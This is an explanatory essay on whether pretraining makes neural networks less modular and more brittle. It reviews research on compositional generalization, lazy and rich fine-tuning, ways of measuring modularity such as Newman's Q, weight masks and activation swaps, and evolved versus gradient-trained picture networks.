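# Does pretraining make what neural networks learn less modular and more brittle?

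## The claim and what a fair test needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, using many simple units connected in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until most of the outputs are correct.

Developers usually train neural networks in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large general dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs that last weeks or months, use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and cover billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has many features (patterns in the input that its units respond to) but is not yet specialised for a particular task. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller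 dataset for the task they care about, such as a collection of radiological images. The alternative is to train from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the task's own examples. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), language researchers adopted pretraining because it gave better performance than training from scratch on each task.

Better performance leaves open how a network does its job. One worry is that the general start has a hidden cost, and that a pretrained network solves its task with a tangle of rules tied to particular contexts instead of separate parts that it can recombine. People tend to state this as one claim, but it is two:

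- Pretrained networks end up less modular than networks trained from scratch on the same task.
- Pretrained networks end up more brittle than networks trained from scratch on the same task.

Modularity concerns the inside of a network and brittleness concerns its behaviour, so evidence for either claim can leave the other untouched.

### What "modular" and "brittle" mean

Modularity has no settled definition. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) list the properties that different fields associate with the word: modules may be autonomous, specialised, reusable, recombinable or replaceable. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) define modularity mainly by each module having a single purpose and the system consistently reusing it for that purpose. A workable definition is that a network is modular when it has parts that each do one job, and a researcher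 can change or remove one part without disturbing the others. In an entangled network, changing what serves one job also changes another.

Researchers test for modularity in a few ways besides the formal scores covered in the next section. They can switch off part of a network and see what the network can no longer do (ablation). They can also look for a subnetwork, a subset of the weights that can do a task by itself, usually by learning a mask that switches each weight on or off. The answer may depend on whether they examine the weights or the circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), deleting a large share of an image classifier's weights made the remaining weights more modular, but the circuits used to recognize each class got no smaller.

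A brittle network is accurate on new examples drawn the same way as its training examples (in-distribution accuracy) but loses much of that accuracy under a distribution shift, when the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Testing for brittleness therefore requires measuring accuracy both in distribution and under a shift.

Brittleness usually comes from a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

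Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that pretrained and fine-tuned models are brittle, meaning they generalize poorly when conditions change, and that modular systems avoid this weakness. This hypothesis about causes may be right, but a small example shows why it needs testing.

### Twelve objects seen, four held out

Suppose a network has to learn the prices of coloured shapes. A circle, square, triangle and star are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and red, blue, green and yellow add 10, 20, 30 and 40. The network trains on 12 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other four.

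| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | held out | 21 | 31 | 41 |
| Square | 12 | held out | 32 | 42 |
| Triangle | 13 | 23 | held out | 43 |
| Star | 14 | 24 | 34 | held out |

One network learns a value for each shape and each colour, eight numbers in all, and adds them. It gives the correct price for a red circle, 11, though it never trained on one. This is compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Another network stores the 12 training pairs as separate facts. It is just as accurate on the training set but has no entry for a red circle.

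Real networks can fall between these two. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out the mathematics for kernel models, a simplified kind of learner whose internal features stay fixed during training. For an object with two properties, what such a model computes on the training set comes to

price = a(shape) + b(colour) + c(shape and colour together).

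The third term exists only for pairs that occurred in training. On a held-out pair it is absent, so the prediction lacks whatever part of the price training had assigned to it. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one of their cases, the model had to add two numbers between −4 and 4 and trained only on the 17 pairs that contained a zero. It learned all 17 perfectly. By their formula, its answers on the other 64 pairs were two thirds of the true sum, so 3 plus 2 gave about 3.3, even though only a fifth of its internal representation was devoted to whole pairs. They found the same kind of shrinkage in ordinary image networks trained on pictures of digits and objects.

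A network can also be modular and brittle, or entangled and robust, unlike the examples so far. If the pricing network had separate parts for shape and colour, but the shape part worked by location, as in the stars and moons, the network would be modular because a researcher could remove the shape part without affecting colour. It would also be brittle, because the shape part would fail as soon as the objects moved. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports a related failure. The models received a factored representation as input, meaning an internal code in which separate properties, such as shape and colour, vary independently. Later layers overwrote that code with memorised training examples, and the models failed on new combinations.

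A network can be both entangled and robust. Suppose the network that stores 12 pairs was trained on pictures taken in every kind of lighting. It may well price those 12 objects correctly in a light it has not seen before. Robustness is always relative to a particular shift, and a change in lighting leaves the pairs the same.

Even on new combinations, separated codes don't always help. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies of one family of image models, including *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), in which models with more disentangled codes did no better on new combinations, or did worse. Some separation is probably still necessary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that vision embedding models can handle new combinations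 only if their codes keep the properties separate in a strict geometric sense.

### Why pretraining might hurt, and why it might help

The case against pretraining is that general data, such as photographs of the world, often show the same properties together, like the red colour and octagonal shape of a stop sign. A network pretrained on such data will have features for many of these conjunctions. Fine-tuning starts from those features and stops once the errors on the task are small. If a few existing conjunctions are enough to fit the 12 prices, nothing in the training pushes the network to represent shape and colour separately. It settles on the nearest solution, which may mix the two. A network that starts from random weights has no such features to reuse.

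The argument for pretraining is that it can teach a network cleanly separated parts, which a small task dataset contains too little information to do. Many rules fit twelve examples, and most of them fail on a thirteenth. General data show circles in hundreds of colours and red on thousands of shapes, and that variation could teach a network to treat colour and shape separately.

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) shows that pretraining can help networks handle new combinations of rules. The networks trained on 4 of 64 tasks, each a different combination of rules, until they reached 90% accuracy on those four. Networks first pretrained on the elementary rules reached 57.97% accuracy on new combinations, significantly better than networks with no pretraining. Those pretrained on simple tasks reached 86.79%. But the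 experimenters had designed the pretraining to teach exactly the parts that the later tasks needed. Data scraped from the internet is not designed that way, and the dispute is over whether pretraining on it teaches separate parts or fixed combinations.

### Two senses of "rich"

How far fine-tuning moves a network from its pretrained features matters just as much, but the word "rich" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. People call pretraining rich when the data are broad and varied. In learning theory, "rich" describes training that changes a network's features a great deal, as opposed to "lazy" training, which changes them little.

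The word "lazy" comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They described training in which the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a straight-line approximation of itself around its starting point:

h(w) ≈ h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting weights, h(w) is the network's output at weights w, and Dh(w₀) is the rate at which the output changes as the weights do. Because that rate stays fixed, lazy training can only put different emphasis on features that already exist. Chizat and colleagues could bring it about by scaling up a network's output, and image networks got worse when they did.

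One sense can easily apply without the other. A network can be pretrained on enormously varied data and then fine-tuned lazily. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) gives each stage its own richness setting and reserves the word "fine-tuning" for the lazy case. An ordinary choice such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, can make fine-tuning lazier or richer. In the simple networks studied in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), small steps kept fine-tuning lazy and the features close to their pretrained state, while large steps made it richer and erased more of what the networks had learned in pretraining.

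Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, make the idea of a "nearest solution" exact. They study diagonal linear networks, a toy model in which each feature of the input has its own separate weights. Many settings of the weights fit the task data, and fine-tuning picks the one with the lowest penalty. When fine-tuning is lazy and depends on pretraining, the penalty is the sum, over all features, of

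(strength after fine-tuning)² ÷ (strength after pretraining).

The penalty for using a feature that pretraining made ten times stronger is therefore a tenth as large. If pretraining left a strong feature for "red circle" and weak ones for "red" and "circle", fine-tuning will rely on the conjunction, as the case against pretraining predicts. If it left strong features for "red" and "circle", the same formula favours the separate features. But lazy networks behave like the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld, so the memorization leak can spoil their answers on new combinations even when shape and colour start out separate.

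At the rich extreme, the penalty no longer depends on pretraining, and fine-tuning is biased toward solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues prove that no network in this model can have both the fullest reliance on pretrained features and the strongest bias toward few features. A middle regime has some of each, and smaller starting weights in the early layers than in the later ones help to reach it. They tested this on an image network, pretraining it on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard picture collection and fine-tuning it on the other two, with fifty random choices of the pair. Shrinking the early layers' starting weights improved accuracy on new pictures from the two classes. They did not measure modularity or accuracy under a shift. Their results do mean that "pretrained" covers more than one condition, so two laboratories could get different answers from the same pretraining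 data because they chose different settings.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A fair test needs at least the same architecture (the layout of layers and units) and the same task data for both networks. Even then, the size of the shared architecture can bias the result. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that larger models are harder to train from scratch on small datasets and generalize worse when they do train, so a comparison using only large models will favor pretraining.

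The task data also have to contain enough information to work out the answer. In the grid above, each shape appears in three colours, which is enough to work out every missing price if prices add. If each shape appeared in only one colour, no learner could tell how much the shape contributed. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts) makes a similar point about COGS, a widely used test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. It compares a COGS task that models generally pass with another on which no current model makes progress, and argues that the difference lies in the tasks.

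Tuning effort is easier to overlook. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) took networks trained from scratch on COGS and raised their accuracy on the new constructions from 35% to 81% by changing only the configuration. Much of the gain came from longer training. The original code stopped training once in-distribution accuracy levelled off, and turning off this early stopping raised the score to 65%. In-distribution accuracy was essentially perfect throughout, so it did not reflect the improvement. Someone comparing a pretrained network with the 35% baseline could have credited pretraining with a 46-point gain that was possible through tuning alone. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern on other language tasks, with generalization still improving many training steps after in-distribution accuracy had levelled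 off.

Equal in-distribution accuracy is therefore necessary for a fair comparison, but not sufficient. A network that never learned to tell the four shapes apart and simply guesses scores 25% on both familiar and shifted pictures. It looks perfectly robust if we measure the drop in accuracy, and very poor if we look only at the shifted score. Neither measure shows whether the network is brittle, because brittleness is the loss of an ability it had in the first place. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between shortcuts, which pass the ordinary test but fail under a shift, and rules that never solved the training data.

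This problem arises because networks trained from scratch often fail to learn hard tasks. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?* (2023), such networks could not learn even the primitive operations, at least with the training settings used, so the experimenters rightly did not test them on new combinations. A fair test of modularity also needs networks that have learned the task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same analysis to six large language models and to GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that fails most of the tasks. The modular organization in GPT-2 was an order of magnitude weaker than in any of the large models, and within individual domains it appeared only in language, the only domain where GPT-2 beat chance.

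Finally, a fair test requires knowing what the model already saw in pretraining. If the general data included red circles with their prices, the held-out red circle is new only to the network trained from scratch, and the test no longer measures the same thing in both networks. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that when experimenters replaced key words in language tests with words absent from pretraining, accuracy fell drastically for the pretrained models but not for the models without pretraining.

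The overlap is harder to trace with images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They used artificial images and controlled which pairings of object and attribute the model had already seen. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairings went from fully seen to fully unseen. They then examined a popular benchmark of real photographs, using a large public collection of captioned pictures as a stand-in for the training data. Only 1.2% of the benchmark's items had no pairings that also appeared in that collection.

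## How modularity is measured, and what networks trained from scratch show

To tell whether pretraining makes networks less modular, we need to know how modular they become without it. Researchers disagree about that, partly because they measure different things. Some group a network's units by how strongly the weights connect them. Others remove the weights used for one task and see which other tasks suffer, or change the network's activity while it runs. Any of these methods can miss real modules or find ones that don't exist.

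### Grouping units by their connections

One can draw a network as a graph, with a point for each unit and a link for each weight, and look for groups of points that have many links among themselves and few to the rest. The standard score for such a grouping is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 and called modularity:

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. The graph has m links, of which L_c lie inside group c. Adding up the number of links at each point in the group gives d_c. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected there if links were placed at random but every point kept its number of links.

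Take two triangles joined by one link, so that m = 7. Each triangle has three links inside it. Two of its points have two links and the point at the bridge has three, so d_c = 7. Then

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36.

Grouping the points by triangle scores higher than putting all six in one group, which gives 0, or moving a bridge point into the other triangle's group, which gives about 0.12.

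But a high score means little by itself, because random graphs also score high, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. Chance makes some regions of a graph slightly denser than others, and there are so many possible groupings that one will match those regions well. The effect is strongest when links are few. In *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) proved that the best score in a large random graph is close to 1 when points average about one link each, and that it falls roughly as one over the square root of that average as links are added. Deleting weights at random could therefore make a network look more modular.

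Q can also miss obvious modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2008), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, describe a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully linked points and a single link to the next group. The true grouping scores 0.876, but merging neighbours into 15 pairs scores 0.888, so a program that looks for the highest Q will report the pairs. Because the score depends on the size of the whole graph, even sharply separate modules can be merged if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, where m is the total number of links in the graph. That threshold is about 13 in this ring, and each group has 10 internal links.

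In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied a related score to trained networks. For each group of units, they divided the weight of the connections leaving the group by the total weight of its units' connections, then added up the results. A lower score means stronger clustering, and the two triangles would score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. To check whether the clustering could be due to chance, they compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within every layer. Large image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied with the training method.

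It is less clear that these clusters do separate jobs. Filan and colleagues made pictures with two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task that lends itself to processing each half separately. As a control, they trained other networks on pictures in which both halves showed the same digit. The first group was more clustered than the control networks relative to shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. Clustering also developed when networks memorized random images, which have no meaningful parts to separate.

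A network can also have tangled wiring even when the functions it computes are separate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks from scratch on four unrelated functions at once. Each of the four outputs depended on only one of the four inputs, so the ideal network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training produced tangled wiring, because one layer can mix the signals as long as a later layer unmixes them, and there are far more ways to do that than to keep them apart. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made no difference, because mixing the signals does not increase the penalty. Separate channels appeared when the researchers added noise that grew with each unit's activity, or an equivalent penalty on the product of a unit's activity and its outgoing weights.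 Even then, the number of training examples needed rose exponentially with the number of channels.

So ordinary training doesn't guarantee separate wiring, even for a task made of separate parts. But a network that mixes four signals and later unmixes them may still handle each one independently, and researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it does.

### Removing the weights for one job

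In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a way to identify which weights a network uses for a particular job. They train a network, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask that turns each weight on or off. They train the mask on examples of one job, with a penalty for each weight left on. The mask can only keep or remove weights, which limits how far the search can change what the network does.

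The next step is to invert the mask, turning off the subnetwork and keeping everything else. If the network can no longer do the first job but can still do a second, the second does not need those weights. The evidence is strongest when the reverse also holds, so that the network can still do the first job without the second job's weights. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries.

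Inverted masks can give misleading results when two jobs share a few weights, because removing one job's subnetwork can wreck both, even if most of their weights are separate. They can also mislead when the network has a backup copy of a part, because removing one copy does no damage and the part looks unimportant.

The search can also produce a subnetwork that the full network never used as a unit, because the switches are trained to delete as much as possible while keeping the answers to one set of examples correct. The result also depends on how parts are removed. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) masked the outputs of units instead of weights. They got noticeably different subnetworks when they set the removed outputs to zero than when they set them to their average values.

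### Swapping activations

The third method changes the activations, the values that units take while the network processes an input, and leaves the weights alone. Suppose the pricing network from the previous section is given a red circle, worth 11, and a researcher thinks she knows which activations hold the colour. She runs the network on a blue square, records those activations and pastes them into the run on the red circle. If they hold only colour, the network should give the price of a blue circle, 21. If it gives 22, the price of a blue square, the activations hold shape as well.

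Networks often spread a property over many units, so researchers usually learn new axes for the activations, each combining many units, and swap values along those. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network trained on a task called hierarchical equality, in which it sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network's weights did not reveal how it solved the task. When values were swapped along learned axes, its behaviour matched a simple algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Swapping single units could easily have missed this.

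But every such result depends on the chosen match between activations and properties, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes, and a flexible enough search will find a match in almost any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also studied the task of completing sentences with the name of the person who receives something, using language models that had random weights and had learned nothing. They still found coordinates in which every swap had the predicted effect.

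Most researchers therefore allow only linear changes of coordinates, which can rotate, stretch and skew the axes but not bend them. Even linear changes can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model writes.

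A swap can still make the extra unit look important, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the unit's value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second direction, which does control the verb, has the value −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one. "Man" is then (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is (1, −0.5). Suppose also that the search picks an axis halfway between the two directions, and so treats their sum as one property. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Swapping in the value for "woman" raises the sum by 2, adding 1 along each direction, so "man" becomes (0, 0.5). The second value is now the one for a plural subject, and the model writes "the man are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose it.

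Sutter, Yao and their co-authors found such false features in pretrained language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A successful swap is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a module.

### Specialized weights, little reuse

Csordás and colleagues used their masks to look for specialization and reuse in networks trained from scratch. Specialization means that different jobs use different weights, and reuse means that the same job uses the same weights wherever it comes up. A network could have either without the other, but it needs both to recombine parts.

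They found some specialization in networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. When only the addition weights were kept, a plain layered network usually added even if the input called for multiplication. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were more entangled.

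Reuse was much rarer. In the next experiment, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The operation was identical and so was the range of numbers, so one adder could have served for both. Csordás and colleagues then masked the plain layered network, with these results:

| Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
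| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Guessing among 100 possible answers would give 1% accuracy. The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights. The recurrent network showed an even cleaner split: removing the weights for a + b left it with 2% accuracy on a + b and 100% on c + d. Whether two tasks shared weights seemed to depend more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same task.

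Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to carry each pair of numbers to the adder in the same format and carry the answer back to the right place. In a plain network, the weights that move information also transform it, so numbers that arrive by different routes tend to be encoded differently. Learning addition a second time may be easier than learning to route the numbers correctly.

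They also used SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They first trained networks on the full range of commands, including ones that combined "jump" with other words. Then they trained masks on a reduced set, in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in all their combinations. If the network applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the weights for "walk twice" should also have handled "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on the "jump" combinations fell sharply. The masks had removed weights that those combinations needed, including almost half of the final-layer weights for producing a jump. The same thing happened on mathematics problems, such as sorting and solving equations, when the masks were trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones.

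Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. I think this is weaker evidence than the double addition result, because "jump" appeared only by itself in the masks' training examples. A mask could drop the connection between "jump" and a general rule for "twice" without doing worse on those examples. The result is consistent with their conclusion, but it would also be consistent with a network that had general rules and a fragile connection to them.

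Image classifiers also had specialized weights. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that only one class needed, accuracy dropped on that class but barely changed on the others. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to call airplanes birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Having separate weights for each class is a kind of modularity, but it doesn't show that the network recognizes airplanes by their shape.

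### One adder for two kinds of input

The clearest counterexample is a small transformer. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain attention layers, which copy information from one position in the input to another. Plain networks have difficulty with this kind of routing.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on short sums, some with variables. Given b = 17 and asked for b + 19, it should answer 36. There were 12 variables, and the sums wrapped around at 59, so that 50 + 10 gave 1. They held out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form. If 1 + 3 was held out, the model never saw 1 + 3, or c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept some variables out of the first position in the training sums and others out of the second. The trained model got 99.4% of the held-out pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with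 variables in new positions.

They then worked out how it did this. The first attention layer attaches each variable's name to the number assigned to it. The second looks up the numbers needed for the sum and brings them to the position where the answer will appear. A block of ordinary units then adds them. The input to that block was almost the same whether a number was given directly or through a variable. When Exoo and colleagues ran the adding part by itself on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time.

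The order of learning also fits the routing explanation. The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables. For a long time it failed whenever the variable b came second in a sum, a position b never occupied in training. The adder already worked, but the model was failing to fetch b's value, and its answers improved once the lookup improved.

This only partly contradicts the double-addition result, because the design of the task made reuse much easier. Every answer came out at the same position, and the model had only one block of units that could do the adding, because the experimenters had left out the other. The model could still have used different units within that block for the two kinds of input, and it didn't. But it was never given two sums with separate inputs and outputs. The data also had to be varied enough. Models trained on less than about a quarter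 of the number pairs did not generalize to the rest, and models trained on too few sums with two variables failed on those. The detailed analysis of the mechanism covers a single training run, although a second run showed a similar course of learning. The experiment shows that training from scratch can produce a reusable part, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens.

### Ten string operations in one network

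*Circuit Compositions* studies a larger network and reports more mixed results. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 58 million weights from scratch on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing, repeating, and swapping the first and last symbols, and then learned a mask for each operation. To check the method, they tested it on small transformers they had built with known working parts, and the masks recovered those parts exactly.

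In the trained network, subnetworks for some operations could also perform related ones. The subnetwork for repeating a string copied strings with 90% accuracy, and the subnetwork for swapping the end symbols did so with 65% accuracy, but the copy subnetwork never repeated a string correctly. This is what one would expect if repeating and swapping used a part that copies. The overlap in units was modest, however, with most pairs of operations sharing between 20% and 30% of the units that either used.

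Scores across tasks can also overstate what a subnetwork can do. On the swap task, the copy subnetwork's output agreed fairly well with the full model's, scoring 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But swapping changes only the two ends of a string, so copying still gets the middle right. At the positions where the two tasks require different symbols, the score was 0.01.

Neither the repeat subnetwork nor the reverse subnetwork could perform a third operation, echo, which repeats only the last symbol, but the two combined did so with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues read this as a sign of some modularity. However, combining the subnetworks lowered accuracy on their original operations, from 86% to 69% for repeat and from 96% to 10% for reverse. This may be partly because the removed units kept their average values from the repeat task. Still, clean modules should have kept performing their own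 operations when combined.

### Modules that single units do not show

All the masks so far switch individual weights or units on and off, so they can miss modules in a network that mixes its signals and unmixes them later. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such modules by dividing a network's activity in three ways: by unit, along rotated axes, and along axes they could also stretch and skew. With each method, they learned one set of axes for each of two tasks, removed one set while the network ran, and measured the damage to both tasks.

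Their index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 30 points on task B and 10 on task A. The index is then 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

They trained recurrent networks from scratch on 11 tasks that neuroscientists use to study decisions and memory. Two of these have nothing in common: one is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to say which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks came in two versions, which differed in how a unit turns its total input into an output. In the tanh version the output levels off at both ends, and in the softplus version it can keep rising. For these two tasks, the index came out as follows:

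| How the activity was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Along rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Along stretched and skewed axes | 0.70 | 0.47 |

How modular the tanh network appears depends on the measure. It appears completely entangled if we test only single units, but fairly modular if we allow a linear change of coordinates.

The flexible axes might have created the separation themselves, so Saha and colleagues tested this on ten other networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a display depending on a cue. The average index was 0.261 when the axes were learned from the true answers, 0.010 when they were relearned from shuffled answers, and 0.0009 for random axes with the same amount of stretching. When two of the 11 tasks shared their main computation, the method should have found no separation, and the index never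 rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

These controls rule out the kind of failure that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes, in which the search succeeds on anything. They are weaker against parasite features, which use real information that the network contains but does not act on, because shuffling the answers destroys that information too. Saha and colleagues show that their networks contain such information. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Their test requires more than prediction, since removing a part has to damage the right task and leave the other intact, but a stray combination of directions might occasionally pass it.

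The same paper reports that pretrained models have separable parts, for content and style in image models and for grammar and meaning in language models. It does not compare these models with untrained or from-scratch versions, so the results cannot show whether pretraining increased or reduced the separation. For these models, Saha and colleagues checked only whether each part retrieved similar images or sentences, and did not remove the parts to see what failed.

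Not every network that looks badly organized will look better in different coordinates. In the double-addition experiment, the simplest one by Csordás and colleagues, removing nearly everything that computed one sum left the other almost intact. No choice of axes can turn two independent adders into one shared adder. Better axes revealed specialization that the tanh networks had appeared to lack. Csordás and colleagues, however, found a lack of reuse, and the double-addition result still supports that finding. The same kind of mask also allows a direct comparison of pretrained and untrained starts, which a later section covers.

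## Two networks that draw the same picture

The network in the previous section that learned addition twice had a flaw that some researchers think is widespread. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", and that large models may be full of them.

A representation is fractured when the network splits one concept, such as how to add, into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts, even though one piece would be enough. It is entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind them. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between independent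 ones.

The two faults don't have to occur together. The double-addition network was fractured but hardly entangled, because its two adders were nearly independent.

### How the two skulls were made

The main evidence for the hypothesis is a pair of small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the position of one pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Each network can draw only one picture, but that picture shows its output for every possible input. Researchers can also map any unit's activity inside the network by colouring each pixel according to how active the unit is there.

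The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, each from a different network. The visitor picked the ones they liked and didn't need to have a target in mind. The software then made random changes to the chosen networks to produce the next 15, occasionally adding a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish their pictures, and other people could breed them further.

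Kumar and colleagues made the second network with gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that did the same computation. They then kept the layout, replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to match the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because both networks have the same layout, gradient descent could in principle have found the evolved solution.

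In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its units show a pattern not already present in an earlier layer. The trained network's units show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and looked at the effect on the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened the skull's mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without affecting the rest of the picture, while in the trained one, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. The examples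 shown are a selection, but the full set is public.

An orderly computation can look messy when researchers examine single units, as the tanh networks in the previous section did. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained network's activity along its main axes of variation, but it looked only slightly more organized. Changing weights in random directions still distorted the trained network's skull, while the evolved network's skull stayed symmetric. These checks make it unlikely that the disorder comes only from the choice of axes, though they are less thorough than Saha and colleagues' search for axes.

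The weight test does favour the evolved network, though. Picbreeder visitors chose among randomly altered copies, so a network whose alterations looked interesting had an advantage in every round, whereas gradient descent rewards only a correct picture. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give this advantage as part of the reason the evolved network is organized as it is.

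Kumar and colleagues also think the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th rounds, long before they looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited the symmetry. The trained network was trained directly on the skull and learned its two sides separately. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary software to reproduce fixed Picbreeder images, with no people choosing which pictures to keep. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. The fixed target may therefore harm a network's structure more than gradient descent does.

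### From a skull to a language model

Neither network was pretrained. The fractured network started from random weights, while the evolved one is more like a pretrained network because it built on features from earlier pictures. Taken literally, the comparison would count slightly in favour of pretraining. Kumar and colleagues instead compare the trained skull network to a language model that learns to match text from the internet. But their hypothesis covers any network trained towards a fixed target, including one trained from scratch on a single task, so it doesn't predict whether starting from pretrained or random weights is worse.

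The experiment doesn't test brittleness either. The networks trained on the whole picture, so there were no unfamiliar inputs to try. Changing a weight damages the network rather than changing its inputs, so it is not a distribution shift.

The argument for extending this result to large models concerns scarce data. A network with plenty of examples can cover every case with many separate pieces, as the network trained to draw the skull does. But when examples are few, it has to apply a principle it learned elsewhere, which it may have tied to other contexts. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect the most harm at the edges of human knowledge, where people have written little.

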